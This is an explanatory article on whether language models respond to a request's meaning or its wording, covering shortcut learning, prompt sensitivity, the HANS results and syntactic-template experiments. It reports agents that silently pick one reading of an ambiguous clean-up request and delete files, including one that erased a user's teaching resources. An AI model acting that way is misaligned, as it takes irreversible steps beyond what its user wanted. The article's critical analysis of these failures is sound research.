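# Do Language Models Read the Task or Its Wording? Surface Form, Ambiguity and Delegation to AI Agents

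## What it means for a model to understand a task

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as does a growing range of software that writes programs, searches the web or manages files. The user describes a task in ordinary language and the system attempts it. For the result to be useful, the model has to respond to what the request means, but researchers have found cases where it seems to respond to the wording instead. The answer may change when the request is reworded without changing its meaning, or stay the same when the meaning does change. Researchers have also found that some models, given an unclear request, choose one interpretation without telling the user. It is harder to determine how common these failures are and how much they matter when a model is doing real work.

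### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

A language model learns from a very large body of text in a stage called pretraining. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. After training on enough text, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage. To write a reply, the system picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the choice of token usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce different answers.

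A model at this stage only continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that both procedures change the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so the result is a different model rather than the old one with a filter added.

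An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model itself only outputs text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its context (instructions, earlier messages and file contents), runs the tools it calls, and returns the results to it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), but warns that usage has not settled. The AI developer Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means scoring the model and the harness together. For instance, a model can't ask the user anything if the harness gives it no way to reach them.

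### Understanding as behaviour

Part of the disagreement over whether language models understand anything is about what "understand" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, distinguish ability-based accounts, which define understanding by what a system can do, from model-based accounts, which define it by what the system has inside. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws (half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time) and gets 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. But if a time is missing from the table, LOOK-UP returns nothing, while EQUATION still produces a sensible figure.

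For someone delegating work, the relevant standard is behavioural. A model understands a task if its output follows what the request means and what its author wanted, and continues to do so when the wording or the situation is new. This standard is based on ability and takes account of LOOK-UP's weakness. It is close to what Lin calls functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) instead looks for understanding in a model's internal organisation. Chen and colleagues treat subjective experience as a further requirement that an account of understanding may or may not impose. A model does not need subjective experience to do a task as its author intended, so the behavioural standard can leave out the question of consciousness.

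The training method does not settle whether a model understands a task, either. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple objective such as next-token prediction can produce complicated internal processing, and that cognitive capacity comes in degrees. If capacity does come in degrees, a failed test is evidence against a model's understanding of one kind of request, but does not determine whether it understands other kinds.

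### One request and the ways it can fall short

The request "Clean up the project folder" has a surface form, semantics and an intent. The surface form is the words, their order, the format and the sentence structure. Syntax, the arrangement of the words in the sentence, is one part of surface form. The semantics is what the sentence literally says, here that somebody should put a certain folder in order. The intent is what the writer wanted done, including what she left unsaid. She may want the duplicate exports removed and the drafts sorted by date, but she would be very upset to lose the raw data, which she didn't think to mention.

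"Could you tidy the project directory?" has a different surface form but nearly the same semantics. Intent can also change while the wording stays the same. The same request probably calls for different actions the day before an audit and after the project ends.

A request is ambiguous when a reader can reasonably take it in two or more ways. "Clean up", for example, could mean deleting what nobody needs or arranging everything into subfolders. In data work it can also mean dropping entries with missing values, and *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes agents that assume it always means this. Many writers distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives "harmful" as an example of ambiguity, because it has several distinct meanings (physical, emotional or reputational harm), and "tall" as an example of vagueness, because it has a single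 meaning with no sharp boundary. "Delete the large files" is vague in the same way, but an agent has to choose a size cutoff to carry it out. Each cutoff amounts to a different reading, so in practice a vague request is ambiguous too.

Suppose she writes instead, "Move everything older than the last release into an archive." Nobody is likely to misread that, but the agent cannot do what she wants unless it can find the release date. This is underspecification, where a request leaves out information needed to do the task as intended. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long agent tasks with details missing, also distinguishes between several valid interpretations and missing critical information. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead treats ambiguous words as a type of underspecification.

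An instruction can leave out a detail without being defective. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, distinguishes a speaker with an unstated preference from one who is indifferent, as in "use any reasonable color scheme". If our user does not care what the archive is called, the agent should just name it, but if she does care, a wrong guess is a failure of communication.

A task is ill-defined when nobody has settled, even privately, what counts as doing it well. "Turn the folder into a proper record of the project" may be ill-defined, if neither the person asking nor her colleagues have a settled view of what a proper record would contain. Anthropic advises test designers to write tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, and notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report's synthesis is comprehensive.

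A clarification is an explicit question that an agent asks the user about information or permission the task needs. It can resolve an ambiguous or underspecified request because the user has the answer. If the task is ill-defined, the user doesn't have an answer yet and will probably need to see a draft or two first.

Real requests mix these faults. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) includes a test message in which a user who is about to leave asks the agent to clean up exported data, delete the "large files that are causing lag", and apply "the new default configuration" to whatever is left. "Large" has no threshold, the message does not identify the configuration, and a deletion may be irreversible. The scenario is plausible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user reports that include one of a coding agent deleting years of teaching resources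 while reorganising a folder. Such work also needs to be judged separately on completion, which is whether the agent finished the work, and compliance, which is whether it kept to the limits on how to do it. An agent can leave a folder well organised and still have deleted files it was told to leave alone.

### Three claims in one phrase

A short way to put the worry about language models is that they "rely on syntax over semantics". The phrase runs together three claims, each of which needs its own test:

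- (a) The output changes when only the wording changes.
- (b) The output stays the same when the meaning changes.
- (c) When the meaning is incomplete, the model picks a reading and does not say so.

Claim (a) is about prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's output or score changes when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. "Syntax" is too narrow a term, since a synonym or a different layout also changes the surface form.

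People who make claim (b) usually suspect that the model learned a shortcut in training. A shortcut is a rule learned from a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on why it is right. The rule fails when the correlation breaks. If nearly every training example containing "clean up" ended in deletion, a model could learn to delete whenever it saw the phrase, even when the sentence continued "but keep every file". Sentence structure can also be the cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) study syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun. They got the answer "France" to a nonsense question built on the template of "Where is Paris located?". They concede that syntax and semantics are hard to separate completely, which is a good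 reason to state the claims, as above, in terms of things an experimenter can alter and observe.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. A system that empties the folder whenever a request mentions it does the same thing however the request is worded, so (a) is false of it and (b) is true. Another system might respond to every change of meaning and still produce a different folder layout for each paraphrase.

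Claim (c) can be true of a model that reads every sentence correctly. "Clean up the project folder" does not specify which files matter, so even a model that understands the sentence perfectly could choose different files from the ones the user had in mind. *ClarEval* calls it "silent failure" when an agent ignores the ambiguity and proceeds on the likeliest assumption, and reports that this is the most common failure when the agent has a single turn to respond. Better reading of sentences would not prevent it, and its presence is not evidence that a model matches surface patterns. People also choose between readings all the time, and this becomes a problem when the choice matters to the user and she cannot see that it was made.

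### Wording against meaning

Claims (a) and (b) are suited to controlled tests because an experimenter can vary wording and meaning separately. Each cell below gives an example and what a model that understood the task would do.

| | Meaning the same | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the same, or nearly | "Clean up the project folder", sent twice. The model does equivalent work both times. | "Delete the drafts I have not sent" becomes "Delete the drafts I have now sent". The model deletes the other set of drafts. |
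| Wording changed | "Clean up the project folder" becomes "Could you tidy the project directory?" The model does equivalent work. | "Clean up the project folder" becomes "Which of these files are over a gigabyte?" The model lists files and moves nothing. |

A model that went by wording alone could behave just like one that understood the task when wording and meaning both stay the same or both change. A test can distinguish the two models only by changing wording or meaning without the other. Changing the wording but keeping the meaning tests claim (a), and changing the meaning but keeping nearly the same wording tests claim (b). Identical wording can also change its meaning if an earlier message or the contents of the folder are different. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) shows how researchers build sets of test questions this way. Starting from "What is the official language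 of France?", one variant keeps the meaning ("Which language holds official status in France?"), another keeps most of the wording but changes the meaning ("What is the national currency of France?"), and a third changes nearly everything ("What is the longest river in South America?").

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from software testing before today's chatbots existed. Its invariance tests edit the input in ways that should not change the output, and its directional expectation tests edit it in ways that should move the output in a known direction. Neither needs an answer key, because both test the relation between two outputs.

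Two results show why it helps to test a model both on pairs of questions that mean the same thing and on pairs that don't. The language model RoBERTa was trained further to judge whether two questions were duplicates. It failed on 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which are the same question. It also failed on every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which are different questions. A model that went by the order of the names would make these mistakes. RoBERTa is long out of date, so the example is useful now for its method rather than as evidence about current systems.

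Repeating a prompt unchanged provides a baseline for testing the effect of rewording it. Anthropic notes that agents behave differently from run to run, so a rewording counts as evidence for claim (a) only if it produces more variation than repetition does. Run-to-run reliability can be measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or by pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Somebody who wants the folder cleaned every week should care about pass^k. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its runs are independent, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%.

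Average scores can also hide the effect. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two sets of answers can each be 50% correct without agreeing on a single item. A model might therefore get the same score on two wordings of a test while getting different questions right, which only an item-by-item comparison of its answers would reveal.

The table has no cell for claim (c), because testing it does not require changing anything. The experimenter gives the model an incomplete request and checks whether the response acknowledges the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write up the answer, sorts responses by whether the agent asked a clarifying question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of recognising any ambiguity. Only the last fits claim (c). *ClarEval* is stricter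 and counts an agent that announces "I will assume the data is sorted" as having failed to clarify. The right standard depends on the work. A reader can object to an assumption stated at the top of a written report, but if an agent mentions its assumption only when it reports that it has deleted something, the user learns of it too late to prevent the deletion.

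## Why training could teach form in place of meaning

A controlled test can show that a model goes by wording, but not why training would teach it to. The simplest explanation is that training rewards correct outputs, and a rule about wording often gives the same outputs as a rule about meaning. A model that had learned to delete files whenever it saw the words "clean up" would score as well in training as one that followed the whole sentence, as long as the two acted the same on every training example.

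### Two rules with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. If many possible models would score about the same on these data, nothing in the training procedure favors the one that works for the right reason, and the procedure returns an arbitrary one. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified. Here, the missing information is the training examples that would tell the rules apart, rather than a detail of a request. They found that training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, could produce models with different shortcuts.

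McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another. They suspected that the standard training set, MNLI, would teach models to treat any sentence built from the premise's words as implied by it. Of MNLI's roughly 393,000 sentence pairs, 2,158 supported that rule and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the second sentence lacked, so a model could explain them with another shortcut about the word "not" without giving up the rule.

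The HANS test set, 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, tests whether models rely on the suspected shortcuts. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the other half.

| Shortcut | Premise | Sentence it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made of the premise's words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
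| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase in the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

All four models they tested did well on MNLI's own test, including BERT, a leading model at the time. On HANS, they were nearly always right where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, which is a very clear example of claim (b). Crowd workers also made mistakes on HANS, but about equally often on both halves (75% and 77% correct), so the shortcuts probably did not cause their errors.

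McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and most of the failures disappeared. BERT's score on the ordinary MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that score alone would hardly have revealed the improvement. The repair was also incomplete. When they left passive sentences that imply their active versions out of the added examples, BERT scored 0% on that type. The remaining passives were all paired with active sentences they did not imply, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them.

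MNLI contained some counterexamples, so the two rules that HANS distinguishes did not fit the training data equally well. An arbitrary choice between them would also not explain why all four models failed in the same direction. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, which *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) describes as a tendency of neural networks to settle on the simplest function that fits the data. This helps, but it is hard to predict which function will be simplest for a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), a study of image models, notes that it remains unclear which correlations training captures.

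These models are old, but newer ones also learn shortcuts. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and made their surnames correlate with facts such as birthplace, varying the strength of the correlation. As it became stronger, models trained on the data recalled facts about known people less accurately. They also answered more questions about unknown people, despite being trained to reply "I don't know". Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. On real factual questions, GPT-5 and other models gave more confident answers when the things named in the question and answer often appeared together in Wikipedia. This result is weaker evidence, since things that often appear together are frequently related in fact. Agents can learn shortcuts too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement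 learning came to associate irrelevant cues with particular tools.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Better training examples corrected much of the failure on HANS. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the stronger claim that no amount of text is enough to teach a model meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, and that intent concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation because it has no access to the intents.

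Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to two English speakers exchanging messages. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can still pass by praising the idea. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus does not understand her. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

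A sensible answer from a later model would not refute them, because they accept that a system trained only on form could score well on tests that don't require perfection. They expect such a system to fail eventually because people keep saying new things. Their claim is therefore hard to test by looking at a model's behaviour.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Justice", for example, has no object to point at. People also learn what a postage stamp is without considering that a country could make stamps out of glass or track them entirely online. On their account, a stamp is defined mostly by its role, which is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A model that has learned how stamps, payment, letters and delivery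 are related therefore has part of the meaning. Text can teach those relations because people's concepts shape what they write, much as measurements of the moon's movement can support a theory of gravity.

One disagreement is philosophical and concerns whether meaning requires a link to something outside language. The other is about how much of the structure of human concepts a learner can recover from text, which Piantadosi and Hill treat as an empirical question that nobody can settle by looking at the training data or objective alone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further reply from Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without ever having perceived it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's text may inherit the reference. Researchers have not reached agreement, and in a 2022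 survey about half of those in language processing thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

For delegated work, each side's concessions are more useful than the dispute itself. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on form, and they count reading-comprehension data as more than form. They also accept that tests embedded in program code, which pair inputs with outputs, give a suitably equipped learner partial grounding. By that reasoning, their argument applies to a model pretrained only on text, but does not clearly apply to one also trained on human ratings or the results of running code. Piantadosi and Hill say that language models still lack, among other things, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words. Text can teach a model what "clean up" usually involves, but it can teach what a particular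 user would hate to lose only if somebody wrote that down.

### Likely text and unlikely text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) derives another, more easily tested expectation from next-word prediction. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood has no bearing on what is right. McCoy, Yao and colleagues also expected such systems to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and the likelihood of the input to matter less than the likelihood of the answer.

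One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. GPT-4 also did better on familiar tasks. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

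Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, suggests why. Choosing the most probable output for a given input is equivalent to choosing the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well an output accounts for the input, and the second measures how likely the output is in general. Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so the first factor alone should determine the answer. But a trained network estimates that factor imperfectly, so several candidates keep some probability, and the second factor then favours the most ordinary of them. GPT-4 decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

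McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. They used plain prompts and acknowledge that asking for step-by-step work can raise the scores a great deal. Their results don't show whether the effect persists in models trained to reason before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first such model. The model's cipher accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely.

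The advantage of common tasks had nearly disappeared in o1-preview, but it returned when the tasks got harder. For example, once every word began with the same letter, the model sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters. The extra computation had apparently made up for the unfamiliarity. The preview dates from September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026 models, but they show that reasoning training can shrink the effect without removing it.

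### Why an unclear request should be the worst case

A cipher has one right answer, and a better model can become more certain of it. Reading an unclear request more skillfully will not remove the uncertainty, because the wording fits several tasks, but the surrounding files or a question to the user might resolve it.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a way to work out what a model should do then. They wanted to explain how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody has told it that the task is to name nationalities. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to infer what kind of document it is reading, since that helps it predict the next word. A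 prompt sets off the same inference. The model behaves as if it weighed every task it knows by how well that task explains the prompt, and then averaged its predictions:

P(output | prompt) = the sum over tasks of P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt).

By Bayes' rule, P(task | prompt) is proportional to the task's probability before the prompt (its prior) times the probability of the prompt given that task.

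Suppose the request is about tidying a folder and only two tasks are possible. The familiar task, deleting clutter, has a prior of 0.9. The intended task, sorting the files without deleting any, has a prior of 0.1. These numbers are made up.

| Wording | Weight of familiar task | Weight of intended task | Probability of intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: favours the intended task 20 to 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.9 ≈ 0.69 |
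| Vague: favours the intended task 2 to 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.2 / 1.1 ≈ 0.18 |

The vague wording points to the right task, and the model weighs it correctly, but the familiar task remains much more likely. The wording would have to favour the intended task by more than 9 to 1 to overcome the prior. Independent hints multiply, so four hints of 2 to 1 each would raise the probability of the intended task to 0.64. A system that always acts on the most likely task would delete files every time it got the vague request, and its output would not reveal the 18% chance that the user wanted something else, which is claim (c). A new employee might make the same guess, but it is a problem because the prior reflects what other people usually wanted.

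The model of prompting behind this example is heavily idealised. Xie and colleagues assume that the language model fits its training text exactly and that a simple random process with hidden states generated that text. Their proof also concerns prompts with a growing number of worked examples, whereas a user often sends one sentence. In their setting, tasks that a model cannot distinguish are fairly harmless because they give similar outputs. But when a request comes without examples, two readings can fit the words equally well and lead to very different actions.

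They also assume that the model already knows the intended task. If the model gave that task a prior probability of zero, no wording could help. When they trained small models on artificial text built from five such "concepts", the models failed on prompts from other concepts. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, though order would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian reader of independent examples. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in statistical prediction, cites evidence that real language models also depart from this ideal. They violate the martingale property, which says roughly that a Bayesian's expected future prediction must equal the present one. The example also leaves out models that can ask for clarification, and training that rewards answering over asking.

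### How large the effect is

None of these theories predicts the size of the effect in a particular model. In the folder example, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. If the two tasks had started out equally probable, the same vague wording would have given the intended one a probability of 0.67. Instruction tuning and human feedback presumably shift such priors, possibly a long way, but the theory does not predict how far, or always in which direction. The direction of the other effects is easier to predict. Errors should favour familiar tasks and likely text, and more strongly when the wording is vague. An experimenter who controls the training data can set the strength of a correlation and measure how it affects the model, as Wang and colleagues did with surnames and others have done with sentence structure.

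## Experiments that tie sentence structure to subject matter

Shaib and colleagues controlled the training data in this way to test whether a model would learn to link particular sentence structures with particular topics, and then rely on that link even when the words meant something else. The shortcuts in HANS depend on the words and clauses that two sentences share, but a link between structure and topic could affect any kind of request. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026.

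### Templates as clues to the subject

"Clean up the project folder" and "Write up the project report" share a syntactic template (verb, particle, determiner, noun, noun) but describe very different tasks. Some templates are more common in certain kinds of writing. Shaib told Zewe, who covered the study for MIT News, that news has its own style, and that a model trained on news learns both what its sentences mean and how they are put together.

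Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive in a domain, meaning a subject area such as geography, when it is far more frequent there than in the dataset as a whole:

P(template | domain) ≫ P(template).

By Bayes' rule, seeing the template multiplies the probability of the domain by the ratio of these two probabilities. Suppose one in ten geography questions has the template of "Where is Paris located?", but only one in 200 of all questions does. The template then makes geography 20 times as probable. If 3% of all questions are about geography, the template alone raises the probability that a question is about geography to 60%. These numbers are made up, but they show why a model might learn to use the template as a clue. The clue can mislead, because "When was Caesar murdered?" has the same template but is about history.

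To find out whether a model goes by the template or by the sentence, Shaib and colleagues write each question in five versions.

| Version | What changes | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing: this is the wording from training | Where is Paris located? | France |
| Synonym | The words, but neither the template nor the meaning | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | France |
| Antonym | Key words become opposites and the template stays | Where is Paris undefined? | None |
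| Disfluent | Random words replace the originals, with the same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | None |
| Paraphrase | The template, but not the meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | France |

The synonym and paraphrase versions test claim (a), and the antonym and disfluent versions test claim (b). "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has no meaning, so a model that answers "France" may be relying on the sentence structure or just on the word "Paris". To find out which, Shaib and colleagues also put each fact into templates from other domains. A model that relies only on the word "Paris" should do equally well in any template.

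### Training the link into a model

The main experiment used OLMo-2, a family of open models, at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. Shaib and colleagues further trained both the base and the instruction-tuned versions, which had already learned from about 3 trillion tokens of text. The facts came from TRex, a collection drawn from Wikipedia that pairs a subject with an object, such as Paris with France, and sorts the pairs by relation, for example country, capital, occupation or genre. The final set had 21,606 examples from 17 relations, covering places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation counted as a domain and had one template of its own.

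Every fact about a country, for instance, followed the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". Facts about genre used a template in which the subject "evidently shares an established relationship with" the object. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording vague because they wanted only the sentence structure to reveal the domain, and a phrase like "is located in" would also have revealed it.

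In the test, the model had to complete a sentence with the right object. In-domain prompts used the template for the fact's own relation, and cross-domain prompts used another relation's template. The table gives the proportion of correct completions by the instruction-tuned models, with the in-domain score first.

| Version | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
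| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |

The models lost about half of their accuracy when a fact was put into another relation's template, with an average drop of 0.51 on the exact version across all six models, base and instruction-tuned. Larger models did no better, and the 13B model lost more than the 7B one. Scores on the synonym version were close to those on the exact version, so the models had not just memorised the training sentences word for word. They also did as well in-domain on antonyms as on synonyms, which led Shaib and colleagues to conclude that syntax can override semantics.

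### What the models had learned

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The sentences were so vague that their meaning hardly determined an answer, and the training data made the template the best clue to the answer the experimenters wanted. "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could end in almost anything, but in training this wording had always introduced a country. The test's answer was "London", so the 7B model's answer, "England", counted as an error. The same model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of the test's answer, "Spain". In training, that sentence's template had been used for facts about what kind of thing something is. Both of the model's answers are reasonable attempts at the relation that the template had always expressed.

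According to Xie and colleagues' account of prompting, the template was good evidence about the task, and an ideal Bayesian reader would have used it too. The experiment does show that models can learn to treat sentence form as a signal after only three passes through the data. Showing that this signal overrides meaning would require a prompt that plainly names one relation but uses a template that belongs to another. If the prompt clearly asked for a capital and the model named a country, that would be a real mistake.

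Another problem with the antonym result is that some of the antonym prompts do not reverse the original. In the antonym prompt for the country relation, the subject "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" the object. To lack a detachment is, roughly, to be associated, so the two negatives cancel. Another antonym prompt, "Common ignorance suggests that" one thing "rarely connects to" the other, does reverse the original. Since the reported scores combine the prompts for all relations, it is unclear how often the models ignored a real reversal.

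The disfluent version tests the template most directly because it keeps the parts of speech and almost nothing else. No model, base or instruction-tuned, gave the expected answer to more than 28% of the nonsense questions in either condition, although Zewe's article says that the models often still answered correctly. The instruction-tuned models did so for only 13% to 24% of in-domain nonsense. Nonsense in another relation's template produced the expected answer at least as often, in 24% to 27% of cases, so the right template didn't help. If a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", it is therefore probably responding to the word "Paris" rather than to the template.

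Shaib and colleagues take the low scores on nonsense to mean that the models separate meaning from structure once a sentence stops being fluent. The scores also suggest that the models did not learn purely a sequence of parts of speech. In the country prompts, the synonym and antonym versions keep small words such as "is", "to" and "a" in place, while the nonsense version replaces most of them. The paraphrases abandon the template but can keep a phrase such as "fundamental association", and the 13B model's score still fell from 0.84 to 0.50 when the paraphrase came from another relation. The models probably linked each relation with a mixture of vocabulary, small words and structure. If so, the finding is about surface form in general, including syntax.

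The experiment also tested only a complete correlation between sentence structure and subject, but real text rarely reserves a structure for a single subject. The strength of the correlation made a large difference in the surname experiment by Wang and colleagues. Some methods that detect false answers from the model's confidence or internal state worked well when surnames predicted nothing, but most of these failed when a surname had a 0.9 probability of determining a person's attributes. There are no comparable results for sentence structure at different correlation strengths, so it is hard to say how strong a link in ordinary training data would have to be before a model relied on it.

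### Testing finished models

Someone testing a finished model cannot set the correlation and often cannot see the training data at all. Shaib and colleagues propose a test with three steps for this situation:

1. Collect templates, either from a dataset whose authors wrote its prompts from fixed templates or with software that finds frequent sequences of parts of speech.
2. Put every test item into every template, and write the synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of each.
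3. For each item, label the templates on which the model answers the exact version correctly as in-domain and the others as cross-domain. Then compare the model's scores on the remaining versions.

For example, if a model names France correctly in templates 1, 2 and 4 out of five, those three are in-domain for this item, and templates 3 and 5 are cross-domain. An item that the model gets right in every template is excluded because it has no cross-domain templates. In the training experiment, "domain" meant a relation that the experimenters had chosen, but in this test it depends on which templates the model gets right.

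Shaib and colleagues also give a formal measure, which averages the sum of two probabilities over the prompts in a domain:

R(domain) = average of [P(expected answer | meaning-breaking version) + P(expected answer | meaning-preserving version)].

The exact and synonym versions preserve the meaning, and the antonym and disfluent versions break it. By Shaib and colleagues' definition, a model relies on the link only if it does well on the meaning-preserving prompts and R differs greatly between in-domain and cross-domain prompts. Because R is a sum, a model that answers every sensible prompt and no nonsensical ones gets the same R as a model that answers half of each. The separate scores for each version are more informative, and they describe what scores different kinds of behaviour should produce.

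| Behaviour | In-domain scores | Cross-domain scores |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the task | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase, low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
| It has memorised facts | High on every version | High on every version |
| It has memorised prompts | High on exact only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| It links certain words with a domain | High on exact and synonym, low on antonym and disfluent | Low on every version |
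| It links a template with a domain | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Low on every version |

The cross-domain scores distinguish a template shortcut from memorised facts. A model that has learned that Paris goes with France will output "France" whatever the template, so its score will not drop.

Shaib and colleagues applied the test to parts of FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection made of fixed templates filled with different content. In one part, Sentiment140, the model labels a tweet's attitude as positive, negative or neutral. The scores are below, again with in-domain first.

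| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |

Three of the four models did much worse on the synonym version when the template was cross-domain. GPT-4o's score also fell from 0.44 to 0.21 on the synonym version of E-SNLI, a set of inference problems, and from 0.81 to 0.38 on summaries of news articles. Shaib and colleagues conclude that large, fully trained models rely on the link between syntax and domain. They also report that sentence structure can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

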